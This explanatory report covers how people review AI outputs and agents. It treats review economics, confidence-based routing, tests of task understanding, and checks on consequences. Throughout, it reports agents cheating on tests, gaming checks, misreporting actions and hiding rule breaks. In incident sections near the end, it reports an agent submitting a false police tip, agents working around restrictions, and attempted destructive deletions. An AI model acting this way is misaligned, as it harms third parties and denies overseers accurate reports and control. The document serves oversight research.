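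The bound assumes that the checker never misses a fault. A checker who catches 44 per cent of faults and finds none in 300 outputs can conclude only that the fault rate is probably below about 2.3 per cent. In the worked example, where the true rate is 2 per cent, that checker would have a 7 per cent chance of finding no faults. It is therefore worth checking a sample much more slowly than the daily flow. Even a valid bound of 1 per cent allows up to 100 faults among 10,000 outputs, and it no longer holds if someone changes the model or the task.

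Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same formula to work out when a company may stop checking. If a fault takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair when found and ten hours to fix later, checking stops being worthwhile once the fault rate falls below about 0.85 per cent. To establish a rate that low, the company must audit 352 drafts without finding a fault.

A team can measure its catch rate, c, by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. It can then estimate how many real faults it missed by multiplying the number it caught by (1 − c)/c. In the example, 88 × 0.56/0.44 gives 112. The estimate is imprecise if the team plants too few errors. A reviewer who catches 9 out of 20 could have a true catch rate between about 23 and 68 per cent, whereas 200 planted errors would narrow the range to about seven percentage points either way. The method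 also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Planting known errors may itself improve detection. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags and tell screeners immediately when they spot one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method with students looking for a rare letter. The students found more of the real targets, with no rise in false alarms. But when there were two possible targets, detection improved mainly for the one the researchers planted more often. An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen.

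### When a review is worth its cost

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for single items. Let p be the probability that an output is faulty, L the loss if a fault goes into use, k the cost of a review and r the probability that the output is still faulty afterwards. Accepting the output unchecked costs p·L on average, and reviewing it costs k + r·L. Review is therefore worthwhile when:

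p > r + k/L

If the reviewer catches a share c of faults, then r is p·(1 − c), and the condition becomes p·c·L > k. In the worked example p·c is 0.88 per cent, so a fault must cost at least 114 times as much as a review. For a three-minute review, that is 5.7 hours of staff time. If each false alarm also wastes ten minutes, this rises to 7.5 hours. Deleted tax records could easily do that much damage, though a misspelt customer name rarely would.

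The rule depends on how good the reviewers are, and a poor reviewer can make the results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated an environmental classifier that passed its doubtful cases to a person, using a policy designed for a reviewer who never errs. Overall accuracy was 92.7 per cent without review. It fell to 91.3 per cent with a reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time, and rose to 93.6 per cent with one who was right 95 per cent of the time.

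It also depends on an accurate estimate of p. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI model, rather than a person, checked figures in short financial briefs. When Lijo told the model that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when Lijo gave the model the true rate.

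Whether to use the AI system at all is a separate calculation. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can pay for itself even if people review every output, provided that checking is much cheaper than doing the work, as it is for copying fields from forms. The tool does not pay for itself when checking costs nearly as much as making the decision.

### Which outputs reach a reviewer

The rule suggests that people should review only the outputs with a high p or a high L. Managers can often judge L from the type of action, since a deletion or a payment can do more damage than a draft email. To estimate p, they usually rely on the AI system's confidence score, which may be badly wrong. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), only about 82 per cent of labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct on the median task.

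One safeguard is to keep reviewing some outputs that the system does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance programme. With the AI's detection rate lowered, 17 jurisdictions met the payment-error target by reviewing only flagged cases. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25.

The number of outputs that need review is also hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Assumptions about the reviewers matter even more. When *READY or Not* (2026) lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23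 percentage points, to 76 per cent.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows that the amount of human review can depend heavily on a technical choice that reviewers never see. Yorke used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. The study tested eight configurations of the model, which varied in features such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. But when Yorke applied the same rule to all eight, flagging any output with a score below 0.99 for human review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. At three minutes per output, the review would take from about half an hour to about 25 hours, depending on the configuration.

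Under the default configuration, the rule flagged 36 per cent of outputs, and the unflagged ones were 83.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.6 per cent overall, so about two thirds of the wrong labels would have reached a reviewer. Under the configuration that flagged the fewest outputs, in which the model reasoned step by step, unflagged outputs were 68.7 per cent accurate, compared with 68.5 per cent overall, so about 98 per cent of the wrong labels would have bypassed review. This may be partly due to how Yorke extracted the scores. When a model reasons before it answers, the score may come from a point in the text before the final label. A public body could make the same mistake without knowing it, and the 37 UK and EU policy documents that Yorke analysed do not consistently call for a check of how the routing works.

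Nobody reviewed the flagged outputs in this study. If reviewers had caught 44 per cent of the wrong labels that reached them, they would have caught about 29 per cent of all wrong labels under the default configuration and less than 1 per cent under the step-by-step one.

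## Testing whether a system understood the task

Yorke could count an AI model's wrong labels because human coders had already labelled the same questions. A manager who asks an agent to remove inactive accounts has no such labels to check against. If the agent removes the wrong accounts, the manager also needs to know why, because the fix depends on the cause.

The agent may have misread the request, taking "inactive" to mean no login for a year. It may have read the request correctly but carried it out badly, for instance by looking up telephone orders under the wrong customer number. Or it may have understood the request but pursued a different goal. For example, if the manager says the job is done when a report lists no inactive accounts, the agent might change the login dates until the report is empty. Clearer wording would prevent the misreading but not the faulty lookup. To stop the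 agent from changing dates to empty the report, the manager would need to use a different check or remove the agent's permission to edit dates.

The manager can begin to separate these causes by describing a customer who never logs in but phones in an order every month, and asking the agent whether that account is inactive. If the agent says yes, it misread the request. If it says no but deletes the account anyway, the fault came later, and the direction of the errors hints at the cause. A wrong customer number will probably lead the agent to keep some inactive accounts as well as delete some active ones, whereas errors made in pursuit of a score nearly always raise the score.

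### How often agents fail in each way

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed classification of such failures. The researchers collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and used an AI model to find complaints about how an agent had handled a task. They found 6,623 failures, which fall into 23 categories and seven groups.

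| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using far too many resources (9.1%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed course (11.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%), taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%) |
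| Social norms | 6.8% | Unwarranted certainty (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Disclosing data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passing a check while missing its purpose |

These figures are shares of complaints, and Mittal and colleagues warn that they do not measure how common each failure is. When 73 experienced users read scenarios and reported which failures they had experienced, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit. Four of the 17 people asked about deceptive optimisation had experienced it. Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, so complaints may undercount them.

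The categories describe what users saw, which is not always enough to identify the cause. For example, "ignoring an explicit instruction" covers both an agent that misread the instruction and one that understood it but did something else. The researchers left out cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the work, so few of the remaining cases involve bad execution.

Deceptive optimisation, more often called reward hacking, most clearly describes an agent that pursues a passing score. Other counts of it vary widely. Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 user reports from other sites, and its page *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* labels 6.0 per cent of them as reward hacking and 43.4 per cent as overeagerness. A report can carry several labels, and nobody has verified the events.

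Controlled tests don't depend on which users choose to complain. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, also gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

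Small gaps in this ranking mean little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was also 4.1 per cent. The gap between 1 and 60 per cent is large enough that a company choosing an agent has good reason to consider it. The rates may not carry over to the company's own work, which could offer more or fewer chances to cheat.

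A cheating rate alone does not establish that an agent understood its task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better evidence from cybersecurity tasks, in which it counted agents as cheating if they left the permitted scope or broke an express rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Explaining the rules again would not have helped with either model.

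### Asking the agent to restate the goal

The easiest test is to have the agent restate the goal and its assumptions before it starts. If a manager asks it to remove inactive customers' accounts and it replies, "I will delete accounts with no login for 365 days," the manager can spot a misreading. A reply such as "I will remove inactive accounts and keep active ones" doesn't help, because it only repeats the request. It helps to ask the agent to describe which customers' accounts it will delete without using the word "inactive".

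Even a restatement that is right in every detail is weak evidence. What a test can show depends on how much more often a system passes when it will apply the right meaning than when it won't. Suppose an agent applies the right meaning in 80 per cent of jobs like this one. It gives a correct restatement in 98 per cent of those jobs, and also in 90 per cent of the jobs it will get wrong. After a correct restatement, the probability that it will apply the right meaning is:

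0.80 × 0.98 / (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 81%

The manager learns almost nothing from a correct restatement. A wrong one lowers the probability that the agent will do the job correctly from 80 to 44 per cent. Restatement is therefore useful for catching misunderstandings, but a correct restatement is not enough reason to approve the job. If the agent passed a different test in only 10 per cent of the jobs it will get wrong, a pass would raise the probability to about 98 per cent.

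The 90 per cent figure is invented, but experiments have found something similar. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time, but failed about four times in ten when they had to write or edit an example of a concept they had just defined correctly. One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

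Those models are old, and current ones surely do better on rhymes, but a system can still explain a task correctly and then fail to do it. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, one of whom had seen a coding agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the code.

Asking for the agent's reasoning as well adds less than one might hope. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Similarly, an agent could write that it had considered telephone orders when only the login dates affected its list. A reviewer can check this by changing the telephone orders and seeing whether the list changes.

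### Clarifying questions

A good question from the agent is stronger evidence of understanding than a restatement. If it asks "Some customers have recent telephone orders but no logins. Do they count as active?", it has almost certainly looked at the orders and noticed the conflict. Silence is harder to interpret, because the agent may have settled the matter correctly, guessed, or never come across the telephone orders, which was Grace's objection to previews.

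Felder and colleagues cite research in which language models asked fewer clarifying questions than people do and often left gaps in a request unresolved. Users seem to prefer a system that asks too many questions to one that asks too few. Participants in a survey by Mittal and colleagues rated needless requests for permission among the least serious failures. But they rated one scenario at a time, and someone who gets forty such requests a day may feel differently.

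A team can test whether an agent asks about missing information by leaving something out on purpose. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted conditions from detailed descriptions of software tasks and made sure the remaining text did not reveal them. Human reviewers then confirmed how the finished software had settled each one. One deleted condition was the rule for scoring unanswered questions in a test of AI models, where a different rule could reverse the ranking.

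Sun and colleagues tested whether AI monitors could find the gaps, which were choices that the software made and the description did not mention. They did not test the agents' own questions. None of the eight models scored above about 0.6 out of 1 on either F1 measure, which falls when a model misses real gaps or reports false ones. If a model looking for unstated choices misses many of them, an agent busy with the task will probably miss some too.

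### Acceptance criteria written beforehand

Acceptance criteria are conditions that the output must meet. For the accounts, one criterion might be that the deletion list includes nobody who has placed an order by any route in the past twelve months. Checking the list against this criterion catches the error whether the agent misread "inactive" or used the wrong customer number. The manager should write the criterion before seeing any output, since criteria written afterwards tend to describe whatever the agent produced. Writing it also makes the manager decide what "inactive" means, which may be most of the benefit.

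Test criteria cover only what their author thought of. In an experiment by Felder and colleagues, one agent passed every test based on the request even though it left out the web and mobile parts of the plan. The tests covered the database and the code around it, but not the screens people use.

Sun and colleagues deliberately made 500 changes to software, each of which altered a documented behaviour while the existing tests still passed. One change made a program accept answers with a similar meaning when it should have given credit only for exact matches.

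An agent can also treat the criteria as the goal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that the experimenters would accept any work that passed the visible tests. In the first round, before the agents could see teammates' work, 33 per cent cheated. This suggests withholding some criteria from the agent. If the agent was told about twenty known telephone customers and the deletion list treats them correctly, the manager should try another twenty.

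### Changing the request, and choosing cases that separate two readings

The next method, which software testers call metamorphic testing, works even when nobody knows the right answer. The manager changes the request or the data in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs the agent again on a copy of the database, and compares the two lists.

A reviewer can test whether an agent understood a request to list customers inactive for one year by changing the request or the data and checking how the list changes. Replacing "inactive" with "dormant" or reordering the rows should leave the list unchanged. Changing one year to two should shorten it, and every account on the new list should also have been on the old one. Adding a telephone order from last week to a listed customer's record should remove that customer from the list. An agent may also give different lists for the same request,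 so it helps to run the original two or three times first to see how much the list varies.

The login-only agent passes most of these tests because its misreading is consistent. It treats "dormant" as it treated "inactive", and its two-year list falls entirely within its one-year list. Only the added telephone order reveals the misreading. Changes that should make no difference reveal an agent that reacts to irrelevant details. To find a misreading, the manager needs a change that matters under one reading and not under the other.

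The most direct way to do that is to write down the two readings and look for customers whom they treat differently:

| Customer | Last login | Last order | "No login for a year" | "No order or login for a year" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two years ago | Last week, by telephone | Delete | Keep |
| B | Two years ago | Two years ago | Delete | Delete |
| C | Yesterday | Yesterday, online | Keep | Keep |
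| D | Yesterday | Three years ago | Keep | Keep |

Only customer A can show which reading the agent used, because the agent would pass on B, C and D under either reading, however often they appeared in the test. A random sample is therefore a poor test. If 1 per cent of accounts resemble A, fifty random accounts have only about a 40 per cent chance of including one, while a single account chosen for its resemblance to A is enough. Customer D would become useful if the manager suspected a third reading, on which only orders count.

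Sun and colleagues applied a strict version of this rule to their altered software. For each change, they wrote a test that the original passed and the altered version failed, and confirmed that the change caused the failure both alone and alongside the others. A team can hold its own test cases to the same standard, since a case that gives the same result under both readings doesn't test understanding.

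This method works only if somebody thinks of the rival reading. A manager who has forgotten that customers telephone will not think of customer A, but the people who take the calls would think of her immediately, so they are the ones to ask for cases. Passing a case rules out only the reading it was designed to exclude. The agent may still have made mistakes elsewhere, and possible side effects of the deletion, such as destroying tax records, need separate tests.

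### What plan review adds

A plan contains a restatement of the task, some assumptions and often criteria, so reviewing one combines several of these tests. How well this works depends on whether reviewers notice what is wrong or missing and whether the agent then follows the plan.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used AI agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Good plans helped, but plans that only seemed plausible led people to trust the agent when they should not have. For example, a plan to delete accounts with no login for 365 days would look more careful if it also included a backup and a summary. Both additions are sensible, but they may make a reader less likely to question whether login is the right criterion.

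The software company Atlassian deployed HULA, a coding agent whose plans engineers must approve before it writes any code. The engineers approved 82 per cent of the plans it generated, as Felder and colleagues report. That figure does not reveal how good the reviewing was. Engineers who recognised every bad plan would approve 82 per cent if 18 per cent of the plans were bad. Engineers who stopped only 45 per cent of bad plans would also approve 82 per cent if 40 per cent were bad, assuming in both cases that they rejected no good ones. (Other records of how often users reject plans have the same weakness.)

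The practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed gave some reasons to doubt plan reviews. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without careful review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later. Several said a plan could depend on facts that appeared in neither the plan nor the code. One plan did not account for a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another fact of this kind is that customers order by telephone.

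Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that breaks a plan into parts that a reviewer can comment on. Its most relevant feature is that the agent must label each assumption as found in the code, stated by an outside source, to be tested, or merely asserted. If an assumption is merely asserted, the agent must also state what happens if it is false. In the accounts plan, "customers who do not log in have stopped buying" would be labelled as an assertion, with the loss of paying customers as the consequence. Grace's objection still applies, because the agent first has to recognise that it is making the assumption.

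Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and one in the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, two widely used coding agents. The tasks were new features for a bookmark manager. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 minutes in the ordinary mode. With Waypoint, the developers made 15 requests to correct or add required behaviour, compared with 7 in the ordinary mode, and 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6. But in 7 of the 32 sessions, they asked for no changes.

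It is unclear whether the extra effort led to better understanding. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, and 15 of the 16 felt that Waypoint had given them a better grasp of what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. This is worryingly similar to what He and colleagues found, though such a short quiz with 16 people could easily miss a real improvement. The experiment also did not measure a catch rate.

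The agents then carried out all 32 plans. Every result passed the tests based on the original request, as did 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan, so review made no difference on this measure. The tasks may have been too easy for current agents. Review did change the details of the results. Of the 51 commitments that developers had added to the plans and the researchers could check, the agents kept 42 (31 of 33 under Waypoint and 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode). The two sets of commitments differed, so the comparison between modes is loose.

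In one case, a developer asked the agent to compare its finished work with every requirement in the request. The agent added this step to the plan and the developer accepted it, but the agent never did the comparison. Someone who read only the plan would have been reassured. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents. The agents often departed from the plans they were given, and poor plans led to worse results than no plan.

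A reviewer has to compare the agent's plan with what it did, which is hard to do from a long log. Sun and colleagues took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off just before the user objected, and asked AI monitors to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. In one session, an agent cleaning up after its work was about to delete data that the user wanted to keep. No monitor scored above about 0.61 out of 1 on any of the study's three measures, even with a method that grouped the evidence by what the agent had been doing.

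### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Mathematics offers the clearest case because software can fully check whether a proof is correct, leaving only the question of whether the definitions and statement mean what was intended. Mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs as code in the programming language Lean, whose kernel, a small core program, checks every step. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes the kernel establishes its statement, so nobody has to read the proof.

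Somebody has to read the formal statement. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) points out that the kernel's acceptance has no bearing on whether the statement matches the conjecture as mathematicians understand it. Small differences are easy to miss. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. For example, "every customer who logged in yesterday and has never logged in owes the company a million pounds" is true because there are no such customers.

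Checking a proof more times does not show whether it proves the intended statement. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites verification files for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which six different kernels accepted. Using six kernels protects against a bug in one of them, but all six would also accept a valid proof of an unintended statement.

A check similar to restatement uses two AI models to test whether Lean code expresses the intended conjecture. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, one model translates the code back into literal mathematical English. It is instructed to preserve any departure from the intended meaning, since it might otherwise correct a wrong statement while translating it. A second model compares the translation with the original conjecture and lists differences, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion.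 This is better than asking whoever wrote a proof what it proves, though both models may miss the same error.

How much people have to read depends on the definitions the statement uses. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that Lean already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Mathematicians could therefore inspect the statement without waiting for a proof. The article also notes that Lean had no definition of a quantum field theory. Anyone who wants to prove something about one must also supply the definition, and a mistake in it changes the meaning of everything that uses it.

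Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization of QFT* what testing whether a system understood the task involves in a simple case. They constructed a theory of particles that do not interact and proved in Lean that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a list of properties that a quantum field theory should have. A theory "exists" in this sense if some mathematical object has every property on the list. If the list is too short, an object that no physicist would recognise as the theory could qualify.

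OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, raised this question on a much larger scale. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the computer-checked proof in October 2026, and that a committee of five outside experts examined and accepted it in November. The committee accepted its proof that the theory exists in four dimensions. The Millennium Prize problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", roughly a minimum mass for the theory's particles, and that part was still open in late November.

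In *Proof by OpenAI of the Existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee of Douglas, Gross and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean's kernel would have accepted the same file regardless of who had done that work or whether the proof answered all of the prize problem or only half.

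## Testing whether a system considered the wider consequences

In the accounts example, an agent could pass every test of understanding and still destroy the tax records. Nobody mentioned tax, so no test based on the request would cover those records.

Wider consequences are harder to check than correctness because most of them lie outside the output. The deletion list contains names and dates, but not the rule about keeping sales records. Effects may come late. The tax office might not ask for the records for three years, and by then the company may have replaced both the agent and the manager. The people harmed are often absent, like a former customer who needs an old invoice for a warranty claim. Some effects appear only at scale. A navigation assistant can save one driver ten minutes by suggesting a quiet street, but giving ten thousand drivers the same advice jams the street.

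*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can filter out actions such as deleting a file or sending an email afterwards. The reviewer therefore has to judge their predicted effects before the system acts.

### A procedure, applied to the deletions

The manager can start with four questions about the proposed action.

| Question | Answer for the deletions | Where to find it |
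|---|---|---|
| What will change? | The accounts disappear, perhaps with order histories, saved addresses and unspent credit | The structure of the database |
| Who is affected? | The customers, the staff who answer the telephone, the accountant | The people and programs that use these records |
| What cannot be undone? | The deletion itself, once the last backup expires | The backup schedule |
| What was left out? | A copy of the sales records, a warning to customers, a list of exceptions | The way somebody last did this job by hand |

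The last question is the hardest because the proposal doesn't show what is missing, and AI systems have trouble detecting omissions too. Comparing the plan with an earlier clean-up helps. If a clerk used to export the sales records first and the agent's plan has no export, the manager can spot the gap without knowing any tax law.

Next, the agent should predict the effects in numbers. It has to do this before the manager tests the job on a copy of the database, since afterwards it could explain any result. It might write that the job will remove 4,000 accounts and change no other records. The manager then runs the test and compares the result with the prediction. Suppose the job also removes 26,000 orders, because the database, like many others, has a rule that deletes a customer's orders along with the account. The manager now knows that the job deletes more than expected and that the agent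 was unaware of this, which is a reason to trust its other predictions less.

A system's prediction is much weaker without a trial. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that imagined the outcomes of their actions in a simulated household, and found that much of the benefit came from restating what the agent already knew when it made its choice. An agent that has never looked at the orders table is therefore unlikely to discover it by simulating its actions. The paper also warns that an agent may trust an optimistic simulation and take an action whose preconditions are not met.

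A trial on a copy shows what happens inside the database but little about the effects outside it. If the warehouse's software reads the customer list every night, a trial on an isolated copy will not show what that software does when 4,000 names are removed. It also will not show whether the change would annoy customers or cause problems with the tax office.

The manager needs to ask about those effects with people who know the affected areas, here the accountant and someone who takes telephone orders. They know about duties and habits that aren't recorded in any table. A specific question such as "Who might need one of these records in the next few years, and for what?" will probably elicit more information than "Any concerns?" Each person will answer only for their own area, though, so the tax problem will go unnoticed if nobody thinks to ask the accountant.

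The remaining step is to release the change in stages. The manager could hide 300 of the 4,000 accounts for a month without deleting anything. If 1 per cent of the accounts belong to people who telephone an order every month, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the batch includes at least one of them, who will ring within the month. This can reveal a mistake that nobody predicted, but only if the person who answers the call reports the missing account. If they just open a new one, the mistake will go unnoticed.

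The waiting period also has to be long enough for the effect to appear. If a customer orders a hamper every December, a one-month wait has only about a one in twelve chance of including that call. No practical delay would reveal the loss of the tax records, so staging can't replace asking the accountant.

Testing for effects that depend on many users requires a different kind of staging, which usually only the system's supplier can do. A navigation company could send 1 per cent of drivers down the quiet street, then 5 per cent, and measure the traffic each time. The first stage alone would look like a success because the street has room for a few extra cars, so the company needs to watch how the delay grows from one stage to the next.

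### Listing a risk is different from weighing it

Asking the agent what could go wrong is often useful, but it doesn't replace the other checks. An agent asked about deleting customer accounts may well mention legal retention periods. This shows only that it can list the risk when asked, and it may have given that risk no weight when it chose what to do.

In September 2026 Anthropic described a case from its analysis of incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but took offensive actions anyway. If a reviewer had asked it about risks beforehand, it might have given an excellent answer and still acted the same way.

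A reviewer can test whether a consequence affects a system's behaviour by changing the consequence and checking whether the behaviour changes too. In the accounts example, the manager could run the agent on two copies of the database. In one copy, each sales record has a note that the company must keep it until 2031. In the other, the date in the note has already passed. If the agent deletes the same records from both copies, it has ignored the note, whatever its risk assessment contains.

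*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea on a larger scale, with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, two conflicting records or an unusually high-stakes action, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Random guessing would score at most 25 per cent.

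The 17 models tested passed an average of 45.7 per cent of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level. On average, the models got 80.6 per cent of tasks right when they should act and 59.1 per cent when they should stop. They passed about 55 per cent of pairs where a risk emerged during the work and about 36 per cent where the stakes were high from the start.

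Liu and colleagues found no sign of the extra caution one would hope for when an agent's action changes something rather than only producing a report. The models stopped correctly in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8 per cent of those that asked only for information.

Not noticing the problem explains only some of these failures. Where the warning sign appeared during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came from agents that had already received it in a tool's response and carried on. One model read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

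In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those in which the agent should have stopped, it took the harmful action and then told the user it had held back. Anyone who read only the closing message would have believed nothing had happened. In a further 17.8 per cent, the agent took no harmful action but never said there was a problem, which is safer but doesn't tell the user what needs fixing.

A model that completed the normal version of a task was no more likely, and if anything slightly less likely, to stop correctly on its twin. A record of good work is therefore poor evidence that an agent considers consequences.

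Newer models have since come out, and it is hard to say how much they have improved. Across generations, Claude models improved at stopping when they should by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at stopping. Liu and colleagues also ran each task only once per model. More importantly, they put every warning sign in the request, the tools or the data, so a good result would not show whether an agent considers effects like the tax rule, which appear in none of these.

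Looking at something can also have a lasting effect. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which reading a piece of information can permanently prevent the agent from making a change it will need to make later. For instance, a firm that opens its rivals' sealed bids may lose the right to revise its own. An agent has to consider which options it would lose by looking, and a reviewer who automatically approves every "read-only" step could miss the problem too.

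### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released on 9 October, groups several cases from the company's own use of Claude into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

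The best-known case involved a police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report at length. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. In July it reached a page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page gave no description.

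The model filled in the form competently, which was more or less the task Anthropic had set. The failure concerned people outside the test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a statement from Philadelphia's police department that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. The instructions mentioned none of these people. Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. This seems plausible, and the difficulty is that a model can affect real people without trying to mislead them.

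The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A false tip to a murder inquiry is arguably destructive, but the model would have had to think about what happens to a tip after someone sends it to apply that rule. Anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions has to foresee the consequences on the agent's behalf and will miss some.

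The harm was small because the website's records marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, ten weeks after it happened, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". A test that visits random pages could have submitted many more forms in that time.

A clearer rule might not have helped. *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) relays a New York Times account of a second case, in which an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a simulated government form. The simulation failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake. The model then went to the real site and submitted the genuine form, which its instructions had expressly forbidden. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

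### Actions blocked inside Anthropic

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports better outcomes. Auto mode uses an AI classifier to examine an agent's riskier actions before they run, and the article gives three examples of actions it blocked during use by Anthropic's own staff.

In one case, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips in the middle of training runs. In another, a user wanted someone to be able to read billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account. In the third, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

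A reviewer would need different knowledge to stop each of these. The access request is the easiest to catch, since anyone who compares "read billing" with "administer everything" can see the mismatch. Stopping the mass deletion requires knowing that other people's jobs are running on those machines. The public upload might look harmless to a reviewer who didn't know the report was confidential, and taking the report down achieves little once strangers have copied it.

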